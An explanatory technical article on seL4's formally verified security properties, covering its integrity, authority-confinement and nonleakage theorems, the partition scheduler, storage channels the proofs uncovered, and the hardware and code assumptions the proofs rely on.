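A running seL4 system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and in 2011 the ARM version had 15 capability types. Nobody could review a policy written at that level of detail, so Sewell and colleagues grouped threads, memory and kernel objects and gave each group a label, typically one for each component of the system. The access control policy is a directed graph whose nodes are labels. An arrow (a, t, b) means that label a has authority of type t over label b.

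| Type of authority | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Reading memory |
| Write | Changing memory |
| Send, Receive | Passing messages through an endpoint or notification |
| Reset | Removing threads that are waiting at an endpoint |
| Grant | Sending capabilities along with messages |
| Control | Anything |

Control, called "Everything" in the 2011 proof, covers every capability that fits none of the other types. A capability to a thread, a CNode or an Untyped region counts as complete control of its target. This overstates some authority, which is safe in an upper bound.

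A function f assigns every kernel object and memory location to one label. Let auth(s) be the authority that exists between individual objects in state s, and let P be the set of arrows in the policy. The policy is an upper bound on the authority in s if:

∀(x, t, y) ∈ auth(s). (f(x), t, f(y)) ∈ P

The policy may allow more than the state contains, but never less.

Capabilities are only one source of the authority in auth(s). Page tables give a program authority over memory. A capability's parent in the derivation tree is another source, because its holder can revoke the child. The proof also treats waiting in a queue of senders as authority to send, because a waiting thread can complete its send after losing the capability.

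### Which policies the theorems accept

Some policies cannot serve as a lasting bound. If the policy lets one component give capabilities to another, for instance, the recipient may end up with authority that the policy does not show. The theorems therefore apply only to policies that are wellformed for the current subject, which is the label of the running thread. A policy is wellformed for subject u if:

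1. u has Control over no label except its own. Otherwise u could make the other component act on its behalf, and there would be little point in separating them.
2. u has every type of authority over itself.
3. Whenever one label has Grant authority over an endpoint and another can receive from it, each of the two has Control over the other.
4. Whenever an interrupt can notify a label, u can notify it too. Interrupts may arrive at any time, and the proof attributes the resulting message to whichever thread is running.

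Conditions 1 and 3 together prevent u from exchanging capabilities with any other label through an endpoint. Sewell and colleagues explained that the conditions are this strict because a sender who puts a capability into a receiver's capability space can later take it away, and so keeps some power over the receiver.

In 2011 the conditions also ruled out a common way of using a server. seL4's combined operation for calling a server and waiting for its answer gave away so much authority that client and server had to share a label. The proof later gained separate authority types for calls and replies. According to *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022), a call now requires mutual Control only if the server also has Grant authority over the endpoint.

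### The two theorems

Let p stand for the policy P, the labelling f and the subject u together. Write Fits(p, s) if P is wellformed for u and is an upper bound on the authority in state s, including authority over interrupts and address spaces. Write s → s′ if a thread belonging to u can take the system from s to s′ by calling the kernel. Authority confinement is the theorem that the policy remains an upper bound:

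Fits(p, s) and s → s′ ⟹ Fits(p, s′)

The integrity theorem limits what the step can change:

Fits(p, s) and s → s′ ⟹ Integrity(p, s, s′)

Both theorems assume the kernel invariants, which the team had already proved for the refinement proof. Integrity(p, s, s′) compares the two states object by object and location by location. Each item must either be the same in both states or differ in a way that a rule permits. The main rules are:

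- The subject may change anything that has its own label.
- It may change the contents of memory if it has Write authority over the memory's label.
- If it has Send authority over an endpoint, it may deliver a message to a thread waiting there. The receiver's registers and message buffer may change only if the transfer completes and the receiver starts running again.
- If it has Receive authority, it may take a message and let the sender continue.
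- If it has Reset authority, it may remove a waiting thread from an endpoint.

Now take a run s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ in which every step belongs to u, and suppose Fits(p, s₀). By authority confinement, if the policy fits sₖ then it fits sₖ₊₁, so by induction it fits every state in the run. The integrity theorem therefore applies at every step. To join the steps, Sewell and colleagues proved two lemmas:

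Integrity(p, s, s)

Integrity(p, s, s′) and Integrity(p, s′, s″) ⟹ Integrity(p, s, s″)

Integrity(p, s₀, sₙ) therefore holds for a run of any length. The second lemma needed its own proof because two permitted changes might together have produced a difference that no rule permits.

Real systems switch between subjects. If no label has Control over another, the same policy can be wellformed for every label, and it still fits when a different subject starts running. Every change in the run is then authorised for whichever subject was running when it happened. Brecknell calls such systems static. Somebody has to show only once, for the initial state, that the policy fits.

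Programs also change memory without calling the kernel, by executing store instructions. A lemma in Data61's *ADT_AC* (2020), one of the seL4 proof files, shows that these writes also respect integrity. If a page table lets the subject write to a location, that permission is part of auth(s), so the policy must contain a matching Write arrow. The lemma relies on the processor obeying its page tables.

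### A subject that can only read

Murray and colleagues apply the theorems to their system of two partitions, which become subjects S1 and S2. The shared page belongs to S1 and the notification belongs to S2. S1 has Send authority over S2. S2 has only Read authority over S1.

Suppose S2 runs a malicious program. Pick any object or memory location x that belongs to S1, and see which rules would allow x to change:

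- x does not have S2's label, so the rule about a subject's own objects does not apply.
- S2 has no Write authority over S1, so it cannot change x as memory.
- S2 has no Send, Receive or Reset authority over S1, so it cannot affect x through a message or by cancelling one.

The only possibility left is that x stays the same. Since x could be anything in S1, nothing in S1 changes, however long S2 runs and whatever calls it makes. The argument does not depend on S2's code.

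This conclusion holds exactly for the abstract specification but slightly more loosely for the C code. In the specification, when a program deletes one of its own capabilities, only its own entries change. The C code may also have to update a link in the derivation tree that is stored beside another program's capability. The guarantee about user memory carries over to the C code directly.

The bound in the other direction, from S1 to S2, is loose. Because the notification has S2's label, S1's Send authority applies to S2 as a whole. The integrity theorem therefore permits S1 to wake a thread in S2 that is waiting on another notification, one to which S1 has no capability. Giving the shared notification its own label tightens the bound. Comments in NICTA's proof file *Access* (2014) recommend this arrangement for endpoints between trusted and untrusted components.

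### When a component has to be trusted

Many useful systems contain a component that must have Control over others. Sewell and colleagues' main example is the secure access controller, a device that connects one user's terminal to several classified networks, one at a time, without letting data pass between them. *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components* (Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone, 2010) presents a design of the device for seL4 and analyses a version with two networks, A and B.

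The design has four software components. A router, which is a complete copy of Linux, passes traffic between the terminal and either A or B. A second copy of Linux runs a web page where the user chooses a network, and a small timer component sends out clock ticks. The router manager carries out the switch:

1. It deletes the router and clears the memory the router used.
2. It wipes the registers and buffers of the network card that serves the terminal.
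3. It creates a new router and gives it access to the terminal and the chosen network.

Only the router manager has access to both networks at once. It has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. Andronick and colleagues modelled the other three software components as programs that might attempt any operation their capabilities allow. They marked network A as contaminated and let the mark spread with every read and write. They proved in Isabelle that network B never becomes contaminated.

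The proof depended on the order of the router manager's actions. When the manager gives the router access to B, the router must hold no data from A, which is true only because the manager deleted the previous router first. The proof also assumed that the kernel enforces access control and that the router manager's code behaves like the model.

The integrity theorem helps justify the assumption about the kernel. It applies directly while the router, the web component or the timer is running, because the policy is wellformed for each of them. It does not apply to the router manager, which has Control over the router. Sewell and colleagues describe a run in which the timer and the web component run first, taking the system from s₀ to s₂. The two theorems limit what can happen up to that point. The router manager then runs and produces s₃. This step requires verifying the manager's own code and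 working out exactly what it does. If it has set up a new router correctly, a new policy fits s₃, and the theorems apply again from then on.

Brecknell suggests handling the trusted step differently, by giving the manager and the components it controls the same label. Control then stays inside the label, and the theorems limit what the whole group can do to everyone else. One still has to prove that the state the manager leaves behind fits a wellformed policy before another subject runs.

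Both methods still require verifying the router manager, but the integrity theorem makes this much easier. One can use it to rule out interference from Linux while reasoning about the manager's code, without reading any of Linux. Sewell and colleagues did not complete a proof of the whole device, which still needed a confidentiality theorem and a way to certify the initial distribution of capabilities.

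### Why a bound on changes is stronger than a check in every call

A reviewer could find a capability check in every kernel call and still not know whether mediation is complete, because a call can check one object and change another. Klein, Murray and colleagues point out in *Provable Security* that sending a message in seL4 can change four things: the endpoint, the sender's state, the receiver's state and the receiver's message buffer. The sender presents a capability only for the endpoint. Similarly, deleting a capability to a page can remove the page from an address space.

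The integrity theorem covers every object in the system and requires a justification for any difference between the states before and after a step, so nobody has to list the paths to an object. If a forgotten path led to an unauthorised change, the theorem would be false, even if the change was a side effect of a call that had passed its check.

seL4 once had faults of this kind. By comparing the specification with a simple definition of access control, the team found two violations. In one, a program could turn a read-only capability to a thread into one that also allowed writing. In the other, a supposedly read-only capability allowed a program to change an object's state. The specification itself permitted both, so the refinement proof had succeeded. The designers had stopped using these rights in their own systems and paid less attention to enforcing them. They fixed the problem by abolishing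 the rights, and updating the refinement proof took less than a person-week.

The team found these faults before the integrity proof began, and the proof uncovered no more. It came to 10,500 lines of Isabelle and took about 10 person-months over four months, more than the seven mentioned earlier. Estimates of the effort needed to prove the same thing directly about the C code vary widely. Klein and colleagues thought it would have taken at least 25 person-years.

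Part of the saving came from using a fixed policy as the bound. The team had twice tried to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model, a classic set of rules for how rights spread between subjects. Both attempts ran into trouble because one seL4 call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities can move or disappear between those steps. With a fixed policy, the team could work upwards through the kernel's functions and show that each stays within the same bound.

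The integrity theorem is weaker in one respect than a check in every call. Suppose one component has two pages under one label, and another component has a writable capability to the first page only. The policy must contain a Write arrow between the two components' labels, and that arrow covers both pages. If the specification mistakenly let the other component write to the second page too, the integrity theorem would still hold. Finer labels help, but they cannot separate everything, because a thread has to share a label with the CNodes and page tables it controls. To establish exactly which capability each operation requires, one has to rely on the abstract specification and the proof that the code follows it.

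### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to analyse. The integrity theorem is the best evidence that a kernel can meet the first requirement, because it covers every change made through a kernel call or an ordinary write. Trusted components are an exception and fall under Anderson's rule for programs that run with the check suspended. The kernel still checks the router manager's capabilities, but those capabilities are strong enough to defeat the policy, so the manager needs the same scrutiny as the kernel.

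Authority confinement strengthens the case that the mechanism is tamperproof. Refinement already rules out corrupting the kernel through its calls, and authority confinement also rules out extending a subject's authority beyond the policy through any sequence of legitimate calls. Devices that write to memory directly remain a danger, and Trustworthy Systems states that it assumes they are absent or well behaved.

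A proof assistant can check a proof too long for anyone to want to read, but people still have to judge whether the definition of an authorised change is sensible. The 2011 definition had eight rules for kernel objects. The version in NICTA's file has eleven, partly because the kernel had gained features. One of these lets any subject's step activate a thread that is ready to restart, since the kernel may do this when it switches threads. Anyone relying on the theorem has to accept that such exceptions are harmless.

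The result also applies only to particular versions of the kernel. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the integrity proof as complete for one 32-bit ARM configuration and one 64-bit RISC-V configuration, and as in progress for 64-bit ARM. The 64-bit x86 version has only a proof of functional correctness.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem cannot show that a policy is the right one. Trying to prove that the policy fits the initial state will expose a mistake by the initial thread, unless the policy contains the same mistake. In the extreme case, a policy with a single label for the whole system satisfies all four conditions and permits every change.

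For the same reason, the theorem gives no protection within a label. If a mail program and a password store share a label, the theorem does not rule out the mail program overwriting the passwords. The kernel may still use their capabilities to keep the two apart, but the policy does not record that separation.

The two theorems cover reading only partly. Read is one of the types of authority, so authority confinement prevents a subject from gaining a mapping to memory that the policy does not let it read. But the kernel itself can read all of memory. If a faulty call copied a word of S1's private data into one of S2's registers, both theorems would still hold, even if S2 had no authority over S1. S1 would be unchanged, S2 would have changed only its own state, and no subject would have gained authority. S2 could also learn about S1's data without receiving a copy, for example if a call failed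 only when the data had a certain value.

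## What does the noninterference theorem add?

The noninterference theorem adds secrecy by limiting what a program on seL4 can find out, whereas the integrity theorem limits what it can change. Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that, in a suitably configured system, what a partition can observe does not depend on the contents of partitions that the policy bars from sending it information. This rules out both the copying and the indirect inference that the integrity theorem would not prevent. The theorem holds for the kernel's C code and covers storage channels but not timing channels. It also does not limit what a trusted intermediary passes on.

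### From hiding actions to hiding contents

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. They defined secrecy by comparing two runs of a system that are the same except that the second leaves out every action by a certain user. If an observer sees the same results in both runs, that user's actions had no effect on the observer, so the observer cannot have learned anything from them.

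Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the idea for a system divided into domains, which correspond to seL4's partitions. Write u ⇝ v if the policy allows information to flow from u to v. Every partition may inform itself. Let α be a sequence of actions, and let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of partitions that may not inform v. The system is secure if, for every α and every v:

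view(v, α) = view(v, purge(α, v))

Here view(v, α) is what v observes after the system starts in its initial state and performs α.

This definition does not refer to objects or access rights, so it covers leaks that an access-control model can miss. In Millen's disk quota example, deleting the high-clearance process's actions changes whether the low-clearance process can get disk space. That difference makes the system insecure by this definition, even if nobody thought to list the quota as an object.

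The definition causes problems when a policy allows information to pass only through an intermediary. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Plain messages enter on the "Red" side and encrypted ones leave on the "Black" side. Message bodies go through an encryption unit, while headers go through a separate bypass because network switches have to read them. Information may flow from Red to both units and from both units to Black, but not directly from Red to Black. Such a policy is called intransitive, because u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w do not imply u ⇝ w.

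This device fails the 1982 definition even if it works perfectly. Every message starts at Red, so deleting Red's actions changes what Black sees. Adding Red ⇝ Black to the policy would fix this, but it would also let Red send plain text straight to Black.

Haigh and Young solved this in 1986 by deleting an action by Red only if no intermediary acts after it. If Red sends a message, the encryption unit runs, and Red sends another message, Black may learn about the first message but not the second. The details are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such policies was incorrect, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for checking a system one step at a time was also wrong. Rushby proved a replacement and checked it with a proof assistant.

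All these definitions require the system to hide that an action occurred. Often it matters more to protect data already in the system. *Information Flow Control Revisited* (von Oheimb, 2004) introduced nonleakage for this purpose, along with a stronger property that combines it with noninterference.

| Property | What it compares | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | A run and the same run without the forbidden actions | Whether those actions happened |
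| Nonleakage | The same actions from two starting states with different secrets | The secrets in the starting state |
| Noninfluence | Runs that may differ in both ways | Both |

Von Oheimb used nonleakage to analyse the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card chip. Outsiders were allowed to notice that the chip had done something, but its keys had to stay inside. The proof exposed one possible leak, in which an outsider could get either a single encrypted value or the encryption key. The designers had already accepted this risk because the chip then locks itself, so the outsider never gets both.

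The seL4 team chose a variant of nonleakage because partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that all of them may know. A running partition can work out which others have already had a turn, so it makes little sense to require that this be hidden from it.

Choosing nonleakage over noninterference gives up less than it seems to. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, recommend noninterference for a system that has to hide whether another process has allocated memory. But in the seL4 proof, the kernel objects that a partition creates are part of its contents, so nonleakage hides them too. The only information that reaches an isolated partition is how many steps the others have taken, which the schedule determines anyway. Nelson and colleagues also found four different kinds of property called "noninterference" in the verified systems they surveyed,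 so the name alone does not establish what a proof guarantees.

### From access policy to flow policy

Nobody has to write a separate flow policy for seL4, because Murray and colleagues compute it from the access control policy. They first find each partition's extent, which is the set of labels it can directly find out about. The extent includes:

- the partition's own label;
- every label over which it has Read authority;
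- any label whose state the kernel reads during one of the partition's calls and reveals through the call's results or effects.

Then u ⇝ v if u can affect any label in v's extent. Here, u can affect a label if the integrity theorem permits a step by u to change something with that label.

In the earlier example, Partition 2 can read a page that belongs to Partition 1, and Partition 1 can signal a notification that belongs to Partition 2. Partition 1's extent is {S1}, and Partition 2's is {S1, S2}. Partition 1 can affect both labels, so the computed policy allows information to flow from it to Partition 2. Partition 2 can affect only S2, which is outside Partition 1's extent, so the policy forbids flow in the other direction. If an ordinary endpoint connected the partitions, the policy would allow flow in both directions.

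The computation adds a partition for the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which partition runs next. Information may flow from the scheduler to every partition, since a partition can detect when it is running, but no other partition may send information to the scheduler. Otherwise, any partition could pass information to any other by influencing which one runs next.

Rushby had proved in 1992 that a flow policy built in much the same way is enforceable by a reference monitor that meets three conditions:

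1. The result of an action depends only on objects that the acting partition may observe.
2. If an action changes an object, the new value depends only on objects that the acting partition may observe.
3. An action changes only objects that the acting partition may alter.

The integrity theorem corresponds to the third condition. The first two concern what the kernel reads on a program's behalf, so checking every change cannot establish them.

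### Who could have informed Work?

An example system, simplified from one that Murray, Matichuk and colleagues used in a talk (*From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, 2013), has three partitions. Internet receives files from the network. Filter checks them for malware and passes the acceptable ones to Work. The policy allows Internet ⇝ Filter and Filter ⇝ Work, and no other flows between the three.

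Whether something in Internet could legitimately have reached Work depends on the order in which the partitions ran. The function sources(n, s, v) gives the set of partitions that may inform v, directly or through others, during the next n steps from state s. If there are no more steps, only v itself is in the set:

sources(0, s, v) = {v}

For n + 1 steps, let r be the partition running in s, let s′ be the next state, and let D = sources(n, s′, v). Then:

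sources(n + 1, s, v) = D ∪ {r} if r ⇝ w for some w in D, and D otherwise

If several next states are possible, the full definition counts a partition only if it qualifies in all of them.

Suppose each partition gets one turn of one step. We work backwards from the last step. The table omits the scheduler's own steps, which do not affect which of the three partitions are in the set.

| Point in the run | Order: Internet, Filter, Work | Order: Filter, Internet, Work |
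|---|---|---|
| After the last turn | {Work} | {Work} |
| Before the third turn | Work runs: {Work} | Work runs: {Work} |
| Before the second turn | Filter runs and may inform Work: {Filter, Work} | Internet runs and may not inform Work: {Work} |
| Before the first turn | Internet runs and may inform Filter: {Internet, Filter, Work} | Filter runs and may inform Work: {Filter, Work} |

In the first order, Internet can send Filter a file, and Filter can pass it to Work. In the second order, Filter runs before Internet, so nothing Internet sends can reach Work until Filter runs again.

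The definition of nonleakage also needs a way to state that a partition v cannot tell two states s and t apart. Same(v, s, t) means that every object in v's extent has the same state in s as in t. For a set of partitions D, Same(D, s, t) means that Same(v, s, t) holds for every v in D. For the scheduler, Same means that its private data agree in s and t, including which partition is running and how much of its turn is left.

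Nonleakage requires the following for every partition v, every number of steps n and all states s and t that the system can reach:

Same(scheduler, s, t) and Same(sources(n, s, v), s, t) ⟹ Same(v, s′, t′)

Here s′ and t′ are any states that the system can reach in n steps from s and t respectively.

For the second order in the table, suppose two states differ only in a password in Internet's private memory, which Filter cannot read. (The page that Internet shares with Filter should have its own label, so that Filter's extent does not include everything in Internet.) The states agree on Filter, Work and the scheduler, so Work must look exactly the same in both after three turns. A program in Work therefore cannot find out which password Internet held, or learn any other secret in that memory.

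Nonleakage also protects Work from Internet. Neither of the other partitions may send information to Internet, so sources(n, s, Internet) contains only Internet and perhaps the scheduler, however long the system runs. Even if malware takes over Filter and Work, it cannot use a storage channel to send Work's files to Internet. Work also cannot send Internet a request to fetch a file, because a request is information and would require a path from Work to Internet.

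### What an intermediary may pass on

Nonleakage guarantees much less when the turns run in the order Internet, Filter, Work. Internet is then in the set of sources, so the condition applies only to pairs of states that also agree on Internet's contents, and it doesn't limit how Work may differ when those contents differ. The theorem remains true even if Filter copies every file to Work, including malware, without inspecting it.

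An intransitive policy therefore lets a trusted intermediary pass on anything it receives. Rushby notes in the encryption example that specifying what the intermediate units must do "is a separate problem". If the encryption unit sends out plain text, the system still satisfies the flow policy.

The theorem guarantees that information cannot go around the intermediary. When Internet runs for a single step, the set sources(1, s, Work) is just {Work}, because Internet may not inform Work directly. What Work can observe after the step therefore depends only on what it could observe before and on the scheduler's state. So information from Internet can reach Work only while Filter is running. This amounts to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked, with Filter as the monitor. Showing that Filter makes the right decisions requires a separate argument.

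Researchers have disagreed about whether definitions of this type are strong enough. Some critics gave examples of intermediaries that release too much, and von Oheimb replies that the fault lies at least partly in how those intermediaries were written. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues discuss a different objection, by van der Meyden, that definitions based on deleting actions are too weak for some intransitive policies. They suspected that the conditions they had to prove for seL4 might also imply versions of van der Meyden's stronger definitions, but left the question open.

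### Checking one step at a time

As with invariants, a condition on single steps is enough to establish nonleakage for runs of any length. Such a condition is called an unwinding condition. For seL4 it is:

Same(scheduler, s, t) and Same(v, s, t) and (r ⇝ v ⟹ Same(r, s, t)) ⟹ Same(v, s′, t′)

Again r is the partition running in s, and s′ and t′ are any states that one step can produce from s and t. Under this condition, what v can observe after a step can depend only on what it could observe before, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if that partition may inform v. Murray and colleagues proved in 2012 that this condition is equivalent to nonleakage, so they could establish nonleakage by reasoning about single steps.

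The proof for seL4 divides into three cases.

**If the running partition may not inform v, and v is not the scheduler,** the integrity theorem shows that the step leaves everything in v's extent unchanged. So s′ looks like s to v, and t′ looks like t. Since s and t looked the same to v, so do s′ and t′.

When another partition is running and v is the scheduler, the proof must show that the partition cannot influence the scheduler's private data. Whether this can be shown depends on what counts as a step. A long kernel call, such as a revocation, checks for interrupts several times, and the number of checks depends on the caller's data. In the model, each check advances a counter visible to the scheduler. If a step ended with the call, the counter would reveal something about that data. Murray and colleagues therefore treated everything a partition does between two timer ticks as one step.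 No other partition can run before the next tick, and by then the counter has the same value whatever the caller did.

**The running partition may inform v.** This case took most of the work. For most kernel functions, Murray and colleagues had to show that the kernel reads only data in the running partition's extent, so the function returns the same result in any two states that agree on that data. They developed rules that automatically combined proofs about small functions into proofs about larger ones. By 2012 they had covered 98% of the functions in the abstract specification in under 15 person-months.

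Some functions have to read data that the caller must not learn. For example, when Partition 1 signals a notification that belongs to Partition 2, the kernel checks whether a thread in Partition 2 is waiting, then either wakes that thread or records the signal. The team had to show that the sender sees the same thing for every state the notification could be in. These proofs needed much more manual work and were among the hardest of the project.

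The same case covers switches between partitions, when information from the old partition could remain where the new one can read it. The ARM version of seL4 has a page of memory that holds information about the running thread and that every thread can read. The team proved that the kernel leaves no information from the previous partition in that page or in the processor's registers.

### The theorem for the C code

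Let s₀ be the state of the system after the initial thread has created the partitions and destroyed itself. The theorem is that the C code satisfies nonleakage from then on, provided that s₀ meets four conditions:

1. The kernel invariants hold.
2. The access control policy is an upper bound on the authority in s₀ and is wellformed for every subject.
3. The timer interrupt is the only one enabled.
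4. Every capability that crosses a partition boundary has a spare copy that no program can delete.

The theorem allows for an attacker who controls all the programs that run after start-up and knows the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system. It depends on the same assumptions about hardware, assembly code and devices as the earlier proofs. The 2013 version was for 32-bit ARM processors. Proofcraft, a verification company that works on seL4, has since completed the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm (Proofcraft, 2026).

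The second condition excludes some useful systems. Filter is acceptable because it only reads from one partition and sends to the next, but the secure access controller's router manager is not, because it has Control over another component. The noninterference theorem covers only partitions whose boundaries stay fixed.

Within a partition, programs can still create threads, allocate and reclaim memory, and exchange capabilities. A partition can also hold a copy of Linux. Earlier separation kernels, small kernels built to keep partitions apart, typically offered no system calls once the system had started.

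### Why the specification had to leave less open

As before, the team proved the result for the abstract specification and used refinement to extend it to the C code. But refinement doesn't preserve every definition of secrecy. In a small example from the 2013 talk by Murray and colleagues, the specification allows a public bit l to become either 0 or 1, and the code sets l to the value of a secret bit h.

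The code refines the specification because h is always 0 or 1, but it lets anyone who can see l read the secret. The specification itself seems harmless because the possible values of l are the same whatever h is. It would satisfy a definition of secrecy that compared only the sets of possible outcomes, even though the code that refines it leaks the secret.

Nonleakage avoids this by requiring every possible outcome from s to look the same to v as every possible outcome from t. The specification in the example fails this requirement because l could be 0 in one outcome and 1 in another. This strictness allows refinement to preserve the property. The code's outcomes are a subset of those the specification allows, so if all the specification's outcomes look alike to v, the code's must too.

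The specification therefore cannot leave open any choice that a user program can observe. The original seL4 specification left several such choices open, for example by allowing the scheduler to pick any runnable thread. The team had to specify how the kernel actually makes each visible choice, then repair the correctness and integrity proofs for the new specification. The new specification still left open some choices that users never see, such as which internal identification numbers the kernel assigns to address spaces.

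### Channels the proof uncovered

Several choices that the specification left open turned out to be potential storage channels. In the C code, these choices depended on data in kernel memory that the specification omitted, and user programs could see the results. Once the specification included that data, the team could prove whether the choices revealed anything they should not.

Deleting objects caused a different problem, which surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when its last capability is deleted. If two partitions have capabilities to the same notification and the first deletes its capability, the kernel destroys the notification only if the second no longer has one. The second partition could therefore send a message in the forbidden direction by keeping or deleting its capability.

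The fourth condition of the theorem closes this channel. During set-up, the initial thread puts a copy of every boundary-crossing capability into an extra CNode that no partition can access, so no partition can delete the last capability to a shared object. But this also means that no partition can ever remove a communication channel, since removing it would send a signal to the partition at the other end.

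The kernel also fails to isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's. The team decided not to rewrite that code, so the third condition requires all interrupts except the timer to be off, and the initial thread gives no partition an interrupt capability. Device drivers therefore have to poll their devices, which was already common practice on separation kernels.

Anyone who builds on seL4 therefore needs to meet the theorem's conditions, because the kernel still contains the deletion and interrupt channels, and a system that ignores the conditions may leak through them. The team's only changes to the C code were a new scheduler and one small change that made verification easier. The proof provided much better evidence of seL4's security, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, aside from those changes, it did not make the kernel more secure.

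The project lasted 21 months and took about 51 person-months:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Adding the partition scheduler | 2 |
| Removing open choices from the specification | 23 |
| Proving information-flow security | 26 |

The new proof has 27,756 lines, not counting repairs to the older ones. It took 51 person-months, about five times as much effort as the integrity proof. Murray and colleagues estimated that working directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

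### The schedule between partitions

seL4 originally chose among all threads by priority, so a thread could signal to lower-priority threads in other partitions by alternately running and sleeping. The new scheduler gives each partition fixed turns and uses priorities only within a partition. In the schedule shown in the 2013 talk, Partition 1 runs for 2 ticks of the timer, Partition 2 for 10, Partition 1 for 5, Partition 3 for 12 and Partition 1 for 5 more, after which the cycle repeats.

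If a partition has nothing to do, the kernel idles until the partition's turn is over. Giving the spare time to another partition would use the processor better, but it would also reveal that the first partition had finished early. The exact moment of a switch can still vary slightly, and the theorem does not cover that variation in timing.

Until 2026, developers had to write the schedule in a C file and compile it into the kernel. Any change produced a different kernel, so a supplier could not provide one verified binary and let customers set their own schedules. A system also could not change its schedule while running.

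*Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposed letting programs load schedules while the system is running. The kernel keeps a list of entries, each with a partition and a number of ticks. An entry of (0, 0) marks the end of a schedule, so the list can hold several schedules. A start index selects which one to use. A program needs the domain capability to fill in entries or change the start index. Changing the index switches schedules immediately. An aircraft, for instance, could have one schedule for the ground and another for the air.

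The change arrived in version 15.0.0, released on 31 March (seL4, 2026). In June, Proofcraft announced that it had verified the new code. Existing users had to replace their C files with code that sets the schedule at start-up.

Klein and colleagues designed the change so that the information-flow proof would still apply to systems where the domain capability no longer exists or is unused. A system can load its schedule at start-up and then delete the capability. A controller that keeps the capability so it can change modes later can influence the scheduler, which the flow policy forbids. It could signal to every partition by choosing when to switch, so it must be part of the trusted computing base.

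They also considered moving the choice of partition out of the kernel and into a user program, as microkernel designers usually prefer. They rejected the idea because it would invalidate the information-flow theorems with no obvious way to restate them. They wrote that "Isolation would no longer be a property of seL4."

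## What do the proofs leave out, and where have faults been found?

The seL4 theorems describe what the kernel does if the hardware, and a small amount of code outside the proofs, behave as the team assumed. Some of those assumptions have turned out to be false. Between 2024 and 2026 the developers fixed several serious security faults, at least two of which affected configurations that have proofs. No known fault has contradicted a proved statement, because each lay either in an unverified configuration or in something the team had assumed.

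### Code that the proofs take on trust

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs, the first of which is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. The Arm version has about 340 lines of assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly. When a program calls the kernel, this code saves the program's registers, and when the kernel finishes, it loads the next program's registers. If it saved a register in the wrong place, the C code might check a request that the program never made. If it failed to load a register, the next program could read the value the previous program left in it.

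The current proofs do not cover the boot code, about 1,200 lines that prepare the machine and create the initial thread. The theorems apply only after this code finishes, and because they rest on induction, they require the invariants to hold at that point. If the boot code gave the initial thread an Untyped capability to memory containing the kernel's own data, a program could turn that memory into an ordinary page and rewrite the data, even if every later kernel call worked as specified. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification.

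A machine also depends on its firmware, the software built into it, to help load the right kernel into memory. *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic found the flaw with an internal AI model and helped to patch it, but the fix could take months to reach machines already in use. Most of the boards that run seL4 are not servers, but every machine runs some software before its kernel, and an attacker who controls that software can load a different kernel.

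The proofs also leave out the management of caches and the TLB. They assume that the kernel's low-level routines manage both correctly and have no other effect on the kernel. If the kernel forgot to remove a TLB entry, a program could keep using a page after losing its capability. Similarly, when the kernel clears a page, the zeros may sit in the cache while the old contents remain in main memory, where anything that bypasses the cache can read them. The model cannot represent this difference because it gives each memory location only one value at a time.

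### Memory, devices and hardware

The proofs cover virtual memory only partly. They fully verify the kernel's control over what programs can access, but the kernel uses virtual addresses too, and the C model assumes that the kernel's own memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. If two kernel addresses led to the same physical location, writing to one object would change another that the proof treats as separate. The team worked out which conditions prevent such problems and proved that the kernel maintains them. However, Isabelle does not check that the list of conditions is complete, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that people could have made a mistake there.

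The assumption about devices matters most for complete mediation. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which means they read and write memory without going through the processor. A network card, for example, copies each incoming packet to an address its driver chooses. The memory management unit checks only the processor's accesses, so it doesn't check the card's write. Although a driver on seL4 is an ordinary program, a malicious one could make the card write to the address of a CNode. The card would then put a forged capability there, bypassing the check that complete mediation requires, and the kernel would accept it.

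The proofs assume that DMA devices are absent or do not misbehave. A system builder can make this true by leaving such devices out or by verifying their drivers. Many machines also have an IOMMU (called an SMMU on Arm), hardware that checks devices' memory accesses much as the memory management unit checks a program's. seL4 can use one on some platforms, but no verified configuration includes it, so a builder who turns it on gains protection but runs a configuration that the proofs do not cover.

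IOMMU support has also been patchy on Intel machines. According to a 2025 copy of the seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*, the developers had tested Intel's IOMMU with only two chipsets. On other chipsets, the kernel might disable the IOMMU, hang during start-up or behave strangely. seL4 also could not yet restrict the interrupts that a device sends through the IOMMU, so giving a device to an untrusted virtual machine was unsafe.

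Even without DMA, a driver can halt the whole system on some processors by writing to a read-only device register. The Foundation therefore requires either a verified driver or a verified component that checks each of the driver's accesses.

The model also assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. A program can flip bits in neighbouring rows of a memory chip by accessing one row over and over. If one of those bits belongs to a page table, a read-only page might become writable without any kernel call. The seL4 Foundation's *Vulnerability disclosure policy* gives Rowhammer as an example of a false assumption that may be impossible to fix. Builders can reduce the danger by choosing physical memory so that bit flips do not cross a protection boundary. The proofs' assumptions can also fail by accident, as when a cosmic ray flips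 a bit or a chip fails because somebody runs it outside its specified conditions.

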